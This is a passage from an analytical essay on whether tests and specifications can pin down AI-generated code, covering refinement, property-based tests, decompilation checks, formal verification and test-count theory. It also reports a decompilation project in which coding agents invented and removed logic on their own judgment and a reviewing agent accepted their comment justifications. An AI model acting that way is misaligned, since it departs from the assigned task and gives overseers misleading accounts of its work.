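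### Refining a request until it is sufficient

Wayne imagines a business person who asks for a tool to convert miles to kilometres. Claude Code could build one straight away, but it would have to decide whether to write a script, a phone app or something else, and the business person would probably be unhappy with the result. So they add that the tool should be a text box on a website. Every program that satisfies the longer request also satisfies the original one, but not the other way round. In Wayne's terms, the longer request refines the shorter one. Adding a test to a suite refines the suite in the same way.

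The longer request still doesn't settle whether a mile is 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609 kilometres. Wayne calls a specification sufficient when the person asking would be satisfied, "within reason", with any program that meets it. How precise the factor must be depends on what the converter is for. A 3,000-mile flight comes to 4,800 kilometres if a mile is 1.6 kilometres and 4,827 if it is 1.609. The difference doesn't matter to a passenger but might matter to whoever orders the fuel.

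*The Spec-Code Gap*, a response to Wayne, refines a pricing function in three steps. The first version requires only that the program calculate the total price of an order. The second adds that discounts come before tax, and the third that the program rounds to the nearest cent and keeps shipping separate. Whether the discount or the tax comes first matters only for some discounts. With a 20% tax, taking 10 off an order of 100 gives a total of 108 if the discount comes first and 110 if the tax does, but a 10% discount gives 108 either way.

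*The Spec-Code Gap* labels the third version sufficient, on the assumption that the customer accepts any program that satisfies it. But this version doesn't specify whether to round each item or only the total. With a 10% tax, three items at 0.33 each come to 1.08 if the program rounds each item and 1.09 if it rounds only the total. The customer may accept both, but nobody can tell until somebody notices the choice. Calling a specification sufficient is therefore a claim about every program that satisfies it, including those nobody has thought of.

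Wayne's example is looser than his definition, which requires every reasonable program in the set to be good. He says that if the business person is happy with whatever Claude makes, their specification was sufficient, because they got a program that solved their problem. But one good result shows only that the set contains a good program. The difference hardly matters if somebody generates a converter once and keeps it. If an agent rewrites the converter next month, however, the factor may change from 1.609 to 1.6, and both versions meet the specification. So only the strict definition addresses the critics' complaint that untested behaviour can change at every rewrite.

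### What "within reason" has to cover

The strict definition depends heavily on the words "within reason". Wayne explains in a footnote that the program must be a good-faith attempt at a reasonable implementation, which excludes a converter that also mines cryptocurrency. Without this condition, hardly any specification would be sufficient, because for any ordinary specification, some programs meet it and also do something terrible. A finite test suite can't exclude them all, since a program could behave perfectly until the day after the tests. But the condition leaves part of the specification unwritten, and whoever writes the program has to supply it.

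This works fairly well between people. A programmer usually knows what customers expect, can ask when in doubt, and has a job to lose. When a model writes the code, "reasonable" becomes a prediction about which programs in the set the model tends to produce. That prediction may often be good, since the Meta rebuilds described earlier suggest that a model fills gaps fairly consistently. But *The Spec-Code Gap* warns that each new model responds a little differently to the same instructions, so a specification that was sufficient for one model may not be for its successor.

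Good faith also doesn't rule out mistakes. Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes having agents reconstruct the source code of an old first-person shooter. After a month the game started and loaded its maps, and the code was very readable but wrong. The agents had invented some logic and removed other logic they considered unnecessary. They had also replaced direct reads of settings from memory with a lookup that needed orders of magnitude more computation. A reviewing agent let such changes through, partly because it accepted the justifications in the other agents' comments. Heumann blames the team's failure to define correctness. These changes were nothing like secret cryptocurrency mining, and a casual observer would have called the program a reasonable attempt.

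Wayne is right that a specification is different from a program, and his definition explains why a short specification can be enough. He doesn't dispute that writing one takes skill. He expects programmers to keep their jobs because he thinks other people can't express requirements in a formal language, and he cites Cucumber, a failed attempt to get business people to do so. So his disagreement with Gonzalez is partly about how much a sufficient specification must contain compared with the code. The amount varies widely between programs and depends on what kind of check is available.

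### Rules that hold for every input

Properties can be much shorter than the code, as the earlier example of sorting showed. Property-based testing turns them into tests. The programmer writes a rule and describes the inputs it applies to, and a tool generates inputs, runs the program on them and reports any for which the rule fails. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-generated code, includes a test of a sorting function written with Hypothesis, a Python tool. The test generates lists of whole numbers and checks that no number in the output is larger than the one after it. But a function that always returns an empty list would pass this test.

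*Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post about verified operating systems, builds up a better specification of sorting. Requiring the output to be as long as the input excludes the empty list, but still allows a function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on. Requiring every number in the output to occur in the input excludes that function too, but allows 0, 0, 1 as the sorted version of 1, 0, 1. The final condition is that each number occurs equally often in both lists. It makes the conditions on length and membership redundant, so two rules are enough, as noted earlier: the output must be in order and a rearrangement of the input. In Python, the test could look like this:

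```
@given(lists(integers()))
def test_sort(numbers):
    result = my_sort(numbers)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
    assert Counter(result) == Counter(numbers)
```

The last line compares how often each number occurs in the two lists. For plain numbers, the two rules allow only one output, because the smallest number must come first, as many times as it occurs in the input, followed by the next smallest, and so on.

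When records have several fields, the rules can allow more than one output. If a program sorts invoices by amount and two of them are for 50, either can come first, since both arrangements are in order and both are rearrangements of the input. But if an accountant had already sorted the invoices by date, some programs would keep the dates in order within each amount and others would scramble them. A third rule, that records with equal amounts keep their original order, allows only one output. The rules also don't limit running time. A program that sorts a million numbers in 20 million comparisons passes, but so does one that compares every pair, which takes about 500 billion.

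The test above can also pass a function that breaks its two rules, even though the rules are mathematically correct. A Python function can change the list it receives, so `my_sort` could empty `numbers` and return it. The test would then compare an empty list with itself and pass. Copying the input before calling the function fixes this.

A property applies to every input, but the tool tries only some of them. The faulty `late_fee` described earlier is wrong only on day 60, and a tool that picks 1,000 of the 65,536 days at random has about a 1.5% chance of including that day. So a property can determine a program's behaviour completely even though many wrong programs pass the test run. The Lobsters thread about the Haskell for all essay contains a similar point about prime numbers. Checking that one number is prime is easier than generating a prime, but checking that an algorithm always generates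 primes may be no easier than writing the algorithm.

Some programming languages can check certain rules for all inputs before the program runs. *The Specification Spectrum* gives the example of matrix multiplication, where the first matrix must have as many columns as the second has rows. In a language with dependent types, which can refer to values such as these sizes, code that breaks the rule won't compile.

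### An existing program as the specification

Testers who can compare a program's outputs with those of a reference program don't need stored answers or a rule. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* points out that this works for any code whose old and new outputs can be compared, from games to banks' batch jobs.

The strictest current version is matching decompilation, in which hobbyists reconstruct a video game's source code from the finished program. According to FanGamesDB's *How a game gets decompiled* (2026), the team first finds the compiler that the original developers used, then splits the game's machine code into files and makes sure that they build back into the original game. Contributors then replace the machine code with C, one function at a time. A function is finished when its C compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original.

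After a disappointing first month, Heumann's team decided that it needed an automatic check of each function against the original. Agents are well suited to this because they can run the check for hours without a person grading their work. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, from 2009, and reports that 83% of its functions now match byte for byte. By October 2026 such work had become so easy that a community of hobbyists shut down, Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*. The automatic check doesn't fully explain the recent successes, because many of them completed projects on which volunteers had already spent five or six years, according to TechSpot.

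Matching bytes is a stronger requirement than matching behaviour. Identical machine code does the same thing in the same time on the same machine, so the check never accepts a program that behaves differently, though it also rejects many correct ones. FanGamesDB notes that with the wrong compiler the output never matches, however correct the C is. A perfect match also doesn't guarantee good source code. *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* says that a good match should also look like something a developer of that era would plausibly have written, with simple control flow and sensible data structures.

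The original game is a complete specification, and nobody has to read it to use it. But it is code, so this success doesn't contradict Gonzalez. It also includes every bug. Heumann's team wanted to fix bugs and make the game run on other systems, but put off this modernisation to focus on reproducing the original behaviour. While the team pursued both goals, the reviewing agent couldn't easily tell a mistake from an improvement.

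New software has no original to match, but each later version can be compared with the one before it. When an agent rewrites `late_fee`, a script can compare the old and new versions on all 65,536 days in well under a second. It finds any change in a fee, even on days no one wrote a test for. I think this is the best available reply to the worry about rewrites, because it protects behaviour that nobody thought to specify. But most programs have too many possible inputs to try them all, so the comparison covers only a sample. The script also reports intended changes along with accidental ones, so somebody has to tell them apart.

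### How long formal specifications are

A formal specification states the rules in a mathematical language, and a proof then shows that the code obeys them for every input. A program called a proof assistant checks each step of the proof. Reviewers who trust the proof assistant can therefore skip the proof and read only the specification, so its length is what matters to them. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* gives sizes for several verified systems, including seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the part of an operating system that controls everything else). The figures are in thousands of lines:

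| System | Specification | Code | Proof | Specification as a share of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 165 | 58% |
| CertiKOS | 1.4 | 6.5 | 95 | 22% |
| SeKVM | 1.7 | 3.8 | 24 | 45% |
| Ironclad | 3.5 | 7.0 | 33 | 50% |

All four specifications are shorter than the code, so the claim that a full specification can't be shorter than the program is false for these systems, at least for the behaviour their specifications cover. But the difference in length is modest, and a line of mathematics may take longer to read than a line of C. For the smallest system in the blog post, which is unnamed, the specification is longer than the code, at about 600 lines against 500.

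The proof has taken the most work. By the same post's count, verifying seL4 took 11 person-years, not including work on reusable libraries. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* puts the original proof at 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages, all written by hand. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* counts only 165,000 lines as handwritten and the rest as automatically generated. It also cites a finding by Matichuk and colleagues that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement, so doubling a specification would roughly quadruple the proof. When the seL4 proof was completed in 2009, it covered 7,500 lines of C, but not another 1,200 lines, mostly startup code, or the 600 lines of assembly language.

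Models can now write many such proofs, which makes the work involved less of an obstacle. But a proof is only as useful as the specification, and even very short specifications are easy to get wrong. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) examined years of students' attempts to formalise one-sentence requirements in a language called Alloy. For a model of university courses, students had produced between 33 and 312 different wrong versions of each requirement, 137 on average. These totals show how many ways there are to get a requirement wrong, but they are not error rates, since they grow with the number of attempts.

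One of the requirements was "Only students can be enrolled in courses". The most common mistake was to write that no professor is enrolled in a course. This rule is one line long, and it passes two sensible tests that GPT-5 wrote, one with an enrolled student and one with an enrolled professor who is not a student. But a person in this model can be both a professor and a student, or neither, so the rule wrongly excludes professors who are also students and allows people who are neither to enroll.

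### Formal specifications written by models

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested whether models can write the specifications themselves. They used the 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of small Python exercises. For each problem, six models received the description and a correct Python solution, and wrote a specification in the language of the proof assistant Rocq.

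The researchers then tested each specification in stages. It first had to be valid Rocq. Next, a model had to prove that the specification accepted the right answer for every test input, an average of 756 per problem. Finally, the researchers planted faults in the Python solutions to produce ten wrong answers per problem, and rejected a specification if the model could prove that it accepted any of them. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote all the proofs because it had done best on specifications written by people.

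Gemini also did best at writing specifications, with 46 (28%) passing every stage. GPT-5 had 25, Claude 4.5 Opus had 24, and the weakest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had two. Together, the six models produced a passing specification for 59 of the problems.

These scores probably understate the quality of the specifications by a wide margin. The researchers spent several person-weeks writing and reviewing specifications for all 164 problems by hand, and only 50 of those passed the same check. When the prover finds no proof, the specification may be wrong or the prover may be too weak, and Yang and colleagues stress that the check can't distinguish the two. The best model came close to the experts on this measure, but nobody knows how many of the 118 Gemini specifications that failed were wrong. A specification that passes may be wrong too, since ten wrong answers can't expose every loophole. The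 models date from late 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably score higher.

The specifications themselves are more informative about length. One problem, `sort_third`, is to sort the numbers at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on and leave the others where they are. Given 9, 1, 3, 7, 8, 2, 5, the function should return 5, 1, 3, 7, 8, 2, 9. The study's specification has three rules: the output is a rearrangement of the input, the other positions are unchanged, and the numbers at every third position are in order. It takes 14 lines as printed. In Python, the body of the function could be:

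```
result = list(numbers)
result[::3] = sorted(result[::3])
return result
```

Here the code is shorter because Python already has a sorting function and can select every third position. A specification reduces length the most when it can leave out a complicated method, but code that calls a library also leaves it out.

About 40% of the handwritten specifications also contained recursive functions, which are small programs that Rocq can run. When the researchers avoided these functions, the specifications became longer and less readable, and Gemini proved fewer of them. This fits Gonzalez's view, since precise specifications of even simple exercises often include code. As Wayne says, such specifications still allow many different implementations, but that doesn't make them easier to write or read than the program.

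### Programs with no short rule

Sorting is an especially favourable case, because a few words determine the correct output for infinitely many inputs. The rules for `late_fee`, by contrast, more or less repeat the code, because the firm could have chosen different fees and limits.

A tax table is the same on a larger scale. A general rule, such as that tax never falls as income rises, still allows countless wrong tables. To exclude them, a specification has to state each band and rate, which means writing the table out again. Testers can still use the government's published table as the specification, but it is about as long as the part of the program that stores the numbers. *The Specification Spectrum* goes further and claims that a formal specification for a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. The claim is plausible but untested,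 since the paper offers no measurements and the systems in the table above are a different sort of software.

User interfaces also consist largely of separate decisions, such as the wording of a button, its position and what happens when the user presses it twice. A rule can require every button to have a label or all text to contrast with its background, but it can't determine the layout. Wayne's idea of sufficiency helps more here than with taxes. Someone who asks for a text box on a website may be content with any of a thousand layouts and can leave the layout unspecified, whereas a taxpayer won't accept just any tax rate. The layout becomes a problem later, when an agent regenerates the page and may move buttons that people have learned to find.

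## How many tests it takes to determine a program

The two rules for sorting determine the correct output for every list. A suite of example tests determines a program only if its expected outputs also determine the outputs for all untested inputs. Whether they do depends on which other programs are possible.

### The case with no limits

If nothing limits the inputs or the program, no finite suite of example tests is enough to determine what a program does. Suppose a program passes the suite and no test uses the input *y*. For any value *v*, a new program that returns *v* on *y* and otherwise behaves like the first also passes every test. Since there are infinitely many possible values, *S*(*T*), the set of programs that pass, contains infinitely many programs that behave differently. The same is true if the only possible outputs are yes and no, because the new program can reverse the answer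 on any one of the infinitely many untested inputs.

*The teaching size* (Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2019) applies the same argument to the examples that a teacher shows to a learning program. It also describes an extreme member of *S*(*T*), a program that stores only the tested inputs and their answers and returns nothing for any other input.

The same problem arises with programs that remember earlier inputs, even if they accept only a few different inputs. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, point out that if the longest test has *N* inputs, a program can behave correctly for the first *N* and incorrectly after that. A version of `late_fee` that counts its calls could pass a test for each of the 65,536 days and give a wrong answer on the next call.

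### Dijkstra and the search for reliable tests

Finite sets of inputs can also be too large to test. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing all 2^54 pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken over 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its lifetime, but every one had to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones users would need. A computer that checked a billion products a second would finish in about seven months, but a thousand such computers would need about 10^19 years to check all pairs of 64-bit numbers.

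Dijkstra concluded that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". People usually quote this remark alone, but he presents it as a corollary of an argument about black boxes. He argues that testing a mechanism as a black box can only sample its behaviour, so a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use its internal structure. His argument therefore applies directly to testing code that nobody looks inside.

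Hillel Wayne's newsletter post *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* discusses exceptions. If there are few enough inputs, one can test them all. One can also divide the inputs into classes, prove that a function that is right for one member of a class is right for all, and test one member of each. For `late_fee`, the classes would be the four fee bands, and one would prove this by looking at the function's three conditions. So this exception also depends on reading the code or having a tool analyse it.

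Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that tests can show a program has no errors if the rule for choosing the tests is both reliable and valid. A rule is reliable for a program if the suites it permits either all pass or all fail. It is valid if at least one permitted suite fails whenever the program is wrong. With such a rule, a single passing suite shows that the program is correct, because if the program were wrong, some permitted suite would fail, and then they all would.

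The rule "test one day from each fee band" is valid for the earlier faulty `late_fee`, because a suite that follows it can include day 60, the only day the function gets wrong. The rule is not reliable, because a suite can also follow it without including day 60, and that suite passes. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that even testing every path through a program is not usually enough for reliability. Their theorem is useful only to someone who can prove that a rule is reliable.

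Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, calls a test set reliable if it reveals an error whenever the program is incorrect, and he proved that no procedure can produce a finite reliable set for every program. For any program *M*, we can write a function `watch(n)` that runs *M* for *n* steps and returns 1 if *M* has finished by then and 0 if it hasn't. If the specification requires 0 every time, `watch` is correct exactly when *M* never finishes. Running a finite reliable test set for `watch` would therefore reveal whether *M* ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs. The argument applies even to a procedure that reads the code.

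These results concern all possible programs. If the program must come from a known finite set, a finite suite is always enough. It can consist of one test for each program in the set that behaves differently from the intended one, on an input where the two differ. Martin (1976) proved this in *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification*, and also proved that the expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the number of programs in the set. The number for a particular program can be very different from the expected number, as the fee function shows.

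### The fee function with a limit on its steps

A step is any place where the fee changes from one day to the next. `late_fee` has three steps, after days 30, 60 and 90. To keep the counts simple, we assume that the program's output depends only on the number of days, not on the date or on how many times it has been called.

If the program has at most three steps, the six tests from the beginning determine it. It charges nothing on day 30 and 25 on day 31, so there must be a step between them. The tests on days 60 and 61 require a second step, and those on days 90 and 91 a third. The program has no steps left, so the fee can't change anywhere else, and the program is right on every day. All six tests are necessary. Without the one on day 30, a program could start charging a day early and still pass the other five with only three steps. Removing any of the others would likewise allow a step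 to move by one day.

If the program may have four steps, the six tests leave one undetermined. This extra step can't fall between days 31 and 60, because the fee is 25 on both days and it would take a second step to bring the fee back to 25. The same goes for days 61 to 90. But the tests cover only one end of the first band and one end of the last. A model might well add a check that rejects any invoice more than 3,650 days overdue as a typing error. The program would then have a fourth step after day 3,650, and all six tests would still pass. A test on day 65,535 catches this and any other single change after day 91, and a test on day 0 does the same for the first band. Eight tests are therefore enough, and both new ones are necessary, because a program with four steps can be wrong on day 0 alone or on day 65,535 alone.

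With five steps the program can be wrong on any single day. It only needs one more line at the top:

```
if days == 5000: return 7
```

This line adds a step just before day 5,000 and another just after it. The same method works for every other day and never adds more than two steps. If a suite leaves out even one day, a program that is wrong on that day can pass, so all 65,536 days need a test.

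The number of tests thus rises from six to eight to 65,536 as the limit rises from three to four to five. `late_fee` needs so many tests under a limit of five because it has only three steps, two fewer than the limit allows. A function with five steps needs at most ten tests under the same limit, one on each side of each step. If there are finitely many possible fees, nearly all functions with at most five steps have exactly five, because there are far more ways to place five steps than fewer. Martin's average can therefore be small even though `late_fee` needs a test for every day.

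*Finite Biased Teaching with Infinite Concept Classes* (Hernández-Orallo and Telle, 2018) defines the teaching dimension of a function as the smallest number of examples that distinguishes it from all others in a given class, and notes that this number is usually unbounded for infinite classes. The teaching dimension of `late_fee` is 6, 8 or 65,536, depending on the class.

### Polynomials

Finitely many tests can determine a program even if it has infinitely many possible inputs. Suppose a program computes a polynomial in *x* of degree at most *d*, meaning that *x*^*d* is the highest power it may contain. Then tests on any *d* + 1 different inputs determine the polynomial. If two such polynomials agree on *d* + 1 inputs, their difference is zero on all of them. But a nonzero polynomial of degree at most *d* is zero on at most *d* inputs, so the two polynomials are the same. Tests on only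 *d* inputs, *x*₁ to *x*_*d*, are not enough, because adding any constant multiple of (*x* − *x*₁)…(*x* − *x*_*d*) to the polynomial leaves the answers on those inputs unchanged.

For example, three tests for a program that should square its input could require 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 4 for 2. These tests determine the program if it must compute a polynomial of degree at most two. If the degree can be three, *x*² + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) also passes them, but returns 15 for 3 instead of 9. A fourth test on any other input excludes this polynomial and every other wrong one of degree three.

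So each extra degree requires only one more test, and the tester doesn't have to choose the inputs carefully, because a wrong polynomial is wrong almost everywhere. Ordinary programs are usually more like the fee function, which can be wrong on just one day, because each condition in a program can confine an error to a few inputs.

### Finite-state machines

Many programs respond to a sequence of inputs and remember something about the earlier ones. The simplest model of such a program is a finite-state machine, which has a finite number of states. In each state, every input produces an output and leads to a next state. A turnstile, an example Vaandrager and Melse also use, can have just two states, locked and unlocked. It starts locked. A push then gives the output "locked" and changes nothing, while a coin unlocks it without any visible response. When it is unlocked, a push gives the output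 "free", lets one person through and locks it again, and further coins have no effect.

Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, published a way of testing such machines that is now called the W-method. Chow started from a design that might be faulty and asked how many states the correct version could have. Later researchers usually apply the method the other way round, to a known specification with *n* states and an unseen program with at most *m*:

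1. Estimate *m*, the largest number of states the program might have.
2. Build a set *P* of input sequences that reach every state of the specification and then try each input there. For the turnstile, *P* contains the empty sequence, coin, push, coin–coin and coin–push.
3. Find a set *W* of sequences that tells any two states apart by their outputs. A single push is enough for the turnstile, because it gives "locked" in one state and "free" in the other.
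4. Form the tests by joining each sequence in *P* to each one in *W*. If *m* is larger than *n*, also insert every possible sequence of up to *m* − *n* inputs between the two.
5. Run each test from the starting state and check the outputs.

If the program has at most two states, this gives three tests for the turnstile: push–push, coin–coin–push and coin–push–push. This list leaves out any test that is the beginning of another. The three tests determine the program completely. A push gives "locked" at the start and "free" after a coin, so the program must be in different states at those two points, and these are its only states. The last push in each test then shows which of the two states the input before it led to.

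Each extra state the program might have doubles the number of tests. With *k* extra states, the method produces 3 × 2^*k* tests, which is six for one extra state, 3,072 for ten and over three million for twenty.

For machines in general, *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) divides each test into three parts: a sequence that reaches a state, up to *k* + 1 arbitrary inputs, and a sequence that identifies the state reached. The first and last parts each need at most *n* different sequences. If the machine accepts *p* different inputs, the middle part has *p*^(*k*+1) possible sequences of full length. Shorter middle sequences add few tests, because most of the tests that use them are beginnings of longer ones. Multiplying the counts for the three parts gives the usual upper bound on the number of tests, which *Complete Requirements-based Testing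 with Finite State Machines* (2021) states as *n*² × *p*^(*m*−*n*+1), where *m* = *n* + *k*.

A cleverer method could not avoid the exponential growth. A faulty turnstile could have a secret code of *L* coins and pushes. If somebody enters the code straight after the machine starts, the next push gives the wrong output, but otherwise the machine works correctly. It needs at most *L* + 1 extra states to track progress through the code. There are 2^*L* possible codes, and only a test that begins with the right one can reveal the fault. Since each test begins with only one code, a suite that excludes all these machines needs at least 2^*L* tests. Edward Moore, who began this line of research in 1956, used combination locks as an example for the same reason, according to Vaandrager and Melse.

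Without extra states, the amount of testing is manageable. Lee and Yannakakis report in *Conformance Testing* that the total length of the tests then grows at most in proportion to *pn*³, and that some machines require that much. Chow worked out suites by hand for parts of three real systems, assuming no extra states. A graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs took about 400 tests, part of a telephone-switching system with 11 states and five inputs took 135, and a process-control module with five states and four inputs took 48. The tests for the process-control module found a subtle error in the order of operations that a suite with full branch coverage could have missed. If the graphics program could have had two extra states, the upper bound for its suite would have been 324 times as high.

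### A lower bound on length

The critics' argument is about the length of the tests, not their number. Suppose a tester fixes a list of inputs in advance so that any two of *N* functions give different answers on at least one input. Running every function on the list then produces *N* different sequences of answers. Since *b* bits can encode at most 2^*b* different sequences, the answers for some of the functions must take up at least log₂ *N* bits.

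A program might store 1,000 arbitrary one-byte numbers and return whichever one the user asks for. There are 256^1000 such functions, so for some of them the test answers come to at least 8,000 bits, or 1,000 bytes. This supports the critics' claim about programs that consist mostly of arbitrary details, such as tax tables. But the same count applies to code, because *N* functions require *N* different programs, some of which must also be at least log₂ *N* bits long. So neither tests nor code can be short for every function, and the argument doesn't show that tests must be longer than code.

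For `late_fee`, the bound is too low to be very informative. If fees are whole numbers from 0 to 255, there are about 2^77 functions with exactly three steps, so the bound is 77 bits, or fewer than ten characters. The code has 84 characters, counting line breaks. If the program is known to have at most three steps, the six tests are a complete suite and have 113 characters, about a third more than the code. A complete suite for a program that may have up to five steps has about 1.5 million characters.

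The answers to the six tests take up only 48 bits, at eight bits each. They can fall below the bound of 77 bits because the list of inputs was not fixed in advance. The tester chose the inputs for this particular function, so they record the positions of its steps. A fixed list that worked for every three-step function would have to include all 65,536 days, since for any day there are two such functions that differ only on that day.

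Well-chosen inputs can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If a polynomial's coefficients are all non-negative whole numbers, two tests determine it, whatever its degree. For 3*x*² + 2*x* + 5, the tests can require an output of 10 for the input 1 and 390 for the input 11. The first output is the sum of the coefficients, so each coefficient is less than 11. The digits of the second output in base 11 are therefore the coefficients 3, 2 and 5. A polynomial with 1,000 coefficients would also need only two tests, but the second output would have about 1,000 digits.

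The argument about fixed lists also doesn't cover properties, which specify behavior without listing answers one by one, or learners that choose the simplest program that fits the examples. It is about how much information the tests provide rather than how much effort they take to read.

### Limits on code that nobody has read

Every small test count in this section depends on knowing a limit in advance, such as three steps, degree *d* or *m* states. Chow says that the tester must use "human judgment" to estimate *m*, usually from the design. A reviewer who hasn't read the code doesn't have that design. Vaandrager and Melse argue that there is typically no sensible way to limit a black box to a small number of states, because each yes-or-no variable in the program can double the number. Adding ten such variables to a two-state turnstile program may give it 2,048 states, and the number of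 tests the W-method requires would then be 617 digits long.

Vaandrager and Melse partly remedy this by proving that the W-method's tests for *k* extra states also cover every program whose states all lie within *k* inputs of a state that the specification's own sequences reach. One of their examples, a model of the software that handles internet connections in the operating system FreeBSD, has 55 states and 13 inputs. With *k* = 2, the tests cover such programs with up to 9,309 states. But by the usual bound, there could be as many as 6.6 million tests, and they may still miss a fault that takes three unusual inputs to reach.

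Stronger assumptions make the suite much smaller. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) gives the example of a coffee machine with four inputs. The W-method produces 112 tests for this machine if there may be two extra states. Only 12 remain if the tester assumes that two of the inputs never help to reach a new state, but Kruger and colleagues concede that nobody can check such an assumption from outside the machine.

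A script can measure the length of code without anyone reading it, but a limit on length is a poor substitute for a limit on steps. In Python, a comparison counts as 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false, so the whole fee schedule fits on one line, with room for an error:

```
return 25*((days>30) + (days>60) + 2*(days>90)) + (days==5000)
```

This program charges 1 too much on day 5,000 and is right on every other day. It has 62 characters, 22 fewer than the original, and replacing 5000 with any other day adds at most one character. So even if a script rejects every program longer than the original, the suite still needs all 65,536 tests. A model is very unlikely to write this line by accident, which is a good reason to trust a much smaller suite, but that reason depends on how models write code rather than on any limit on size.

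A firm can enforce a limit through the design. It could write and check a short function that looks up the fee in a table of three cutoff days and four fees, and let the model change only the table. Six tests would then determine the fee for every day. But the tests contain twelve numbers and the table only seven, so the reviewer might as well read the table.

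## When a few examples are shorter than the program

Infinitely many programs can pass a finite test suite, but a model writes only one of them. If the model always chose by a known rule, the tests would only have to exclude the wrong programs that the rule ranks above the right one. A few examples could then be enough to specify the right program. This is the strongest theoretical reply to the claim that complete tests must be longer than the code.

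### A learner that prefers short programs

In *The teaching size*, Telle and colleagues describe a learner that tries all programs from shortest to longest and returns the first one that gives the right output for every example. It tries programs of the same length in alphabetical order. A teaching set is a set of examples for which this learner returns the intended program.

In the learner's order, only finitely many programs come before the shortest one with the intended behaviour. Each gives a wrong output for some input, so one example with that input excludes it. A finite teaching set therefore exists for any behaviour that some program can produce within a fixed time limit. The learner needs the limit because it can't distinguish a slow program from one that never stops.

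Counting examples can be misleading because a single example may be very long. The polynomial with 1,000 coefficients in the previous section needed only two tests, but one had an output of about 1,000 digits. Telle and colleagues therefore use a program's teaching size, which is the number of bits in its smallest teaching set.

### Teaching a program to shift its input

Their experiments use P3, a language with seven instructions that can express any computation. A P3 program works on a row of cells. The input is a string of 0s and 1s in that row, and all the cells on either side of it contain dots. A pointer starts at the first symbol of the input. `<` and `>` move the pointer left and right, and `o` prints the symbol at the pointer. `+` changes that symbol to the next one in the cycle 0, 1, dot, and `-` changes it to the previous one. Brackets enclose a loop, which repeats until the pointer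 is on a dot.

One of the programs moves the first symbol of its input to the end, so that 10010 becomes 00101. It has 11 instructions:

```
>[o>]<[<]>o
```

1. `>` moves the pointer to the second symbol.
2. `[o>]` prints every symbol from there to the end.
3. `<[<]>` takes the pointer back to the first symbol.
4. `o` prints that symbol.

This program can be learned from two examples, in which 0100 should give 1000 and 10010 should give 00101. None of the roughly 330 million sequences of up to ten instructions produces both outputs.

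One example isn't enough to rule out two wrong programs of seven instructions each, `>[o>]+o` and `>[o>]-o`. Both start like the real program, by printing everything after the first symbol. The real program then goes back and prints the first symbol, but these two change the dot after the input into a fixed symbol and print that. The `+` program always prints 0 last, so it is right whenever the input starts with 0, and the `-` program always prints 1 last, so it is right whenever the input starts with 1. Any single example therefore fits one of them, however long its input. The example with 0100 rules out the `-` program, and the example with 10010 rules out the `+` program.

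The two examples alone don't rule out longer programs. A program that shifts short inputs correctly but prints nothing for inputs longer than 100 symbols would pass both. The learner never returns that program, but only because it finds the 11-instruction program first.

### Comparing examples and programs in bits

Telle and colleagues then generated every set of examples with at most seven symbols in total. They removed sets that contradicted themselves, contained repeated pairs or had only empty outputs, which left 17,252. The learner found a program for each set, 5,062 different programs in all. Of these, 663 needed one input-output pair, 2,563 needed two, 1,689 needed three and 147 needed four.

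To compare lengths, the researchers repeated the exercise with a more compact code for the examples, which could total up to 15 bits. Each P3 instruction counts as about 2.8 bits, since there are seven possible instructions. In almost every case, the examples took fewer bits than the program. For instance, in the one-example experiments, the learner returns `-[oooo-]` when told that an empty input should give 11110000. This program turns a dot into a 1, prints it four times, lowers it to 0, prints that four times, and stops after lowering the 0 to a dot. The example takes 16 bits in the compact code, compared with 22 for the program.

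The method favours this result, which limits how far it generalises. The collection leaves out every program that needs more than 15 bits of examples. A program with six or more instructions takes over 16 bits, so any such program in the collection must be longer than its examples. P3 is also a wordy language, which may need two instructions, or 5.6 bits, to print a single binary digit. The two printed examples for the shift program are longer than the program itself, at 38 bits against 31 in the same code, although a smaller teaching set may exist.

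*When Redundancy Matters* (Ferri, Garigliotti and colleagues, 2024) also found that the examples were usually shorter than the programs. Its learner also assumes that a teacher would have used a smaller set of examples for a simpler program, so it can rule out programs that fit the examples but would have been taught with a smaller set. But the P3 experiment used sets of at most six symbols, so it has the same weakness.

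The program `-[oooo-]` also shows that a short teaching set can leave out what a human reader needs. The program prints 0000 when the input is 1 and nothing when the input is 0. One example is enough to teach the learner exactly this program, because the learner fills in the rest, but a reviewer who read only that example would not guess the program.

### What the learner has to know already

Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Conditional Teaching Size*, proved a limit on how much shorter than the program its examples can be. Suppose somebody packs the learner and a teaching set into a single file. Running the file produces the intended program, so the file is itself a description of that program. The shortest description therefore can't be longer than the file:

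shortest description of the program ≤ teaching size + size of the learner

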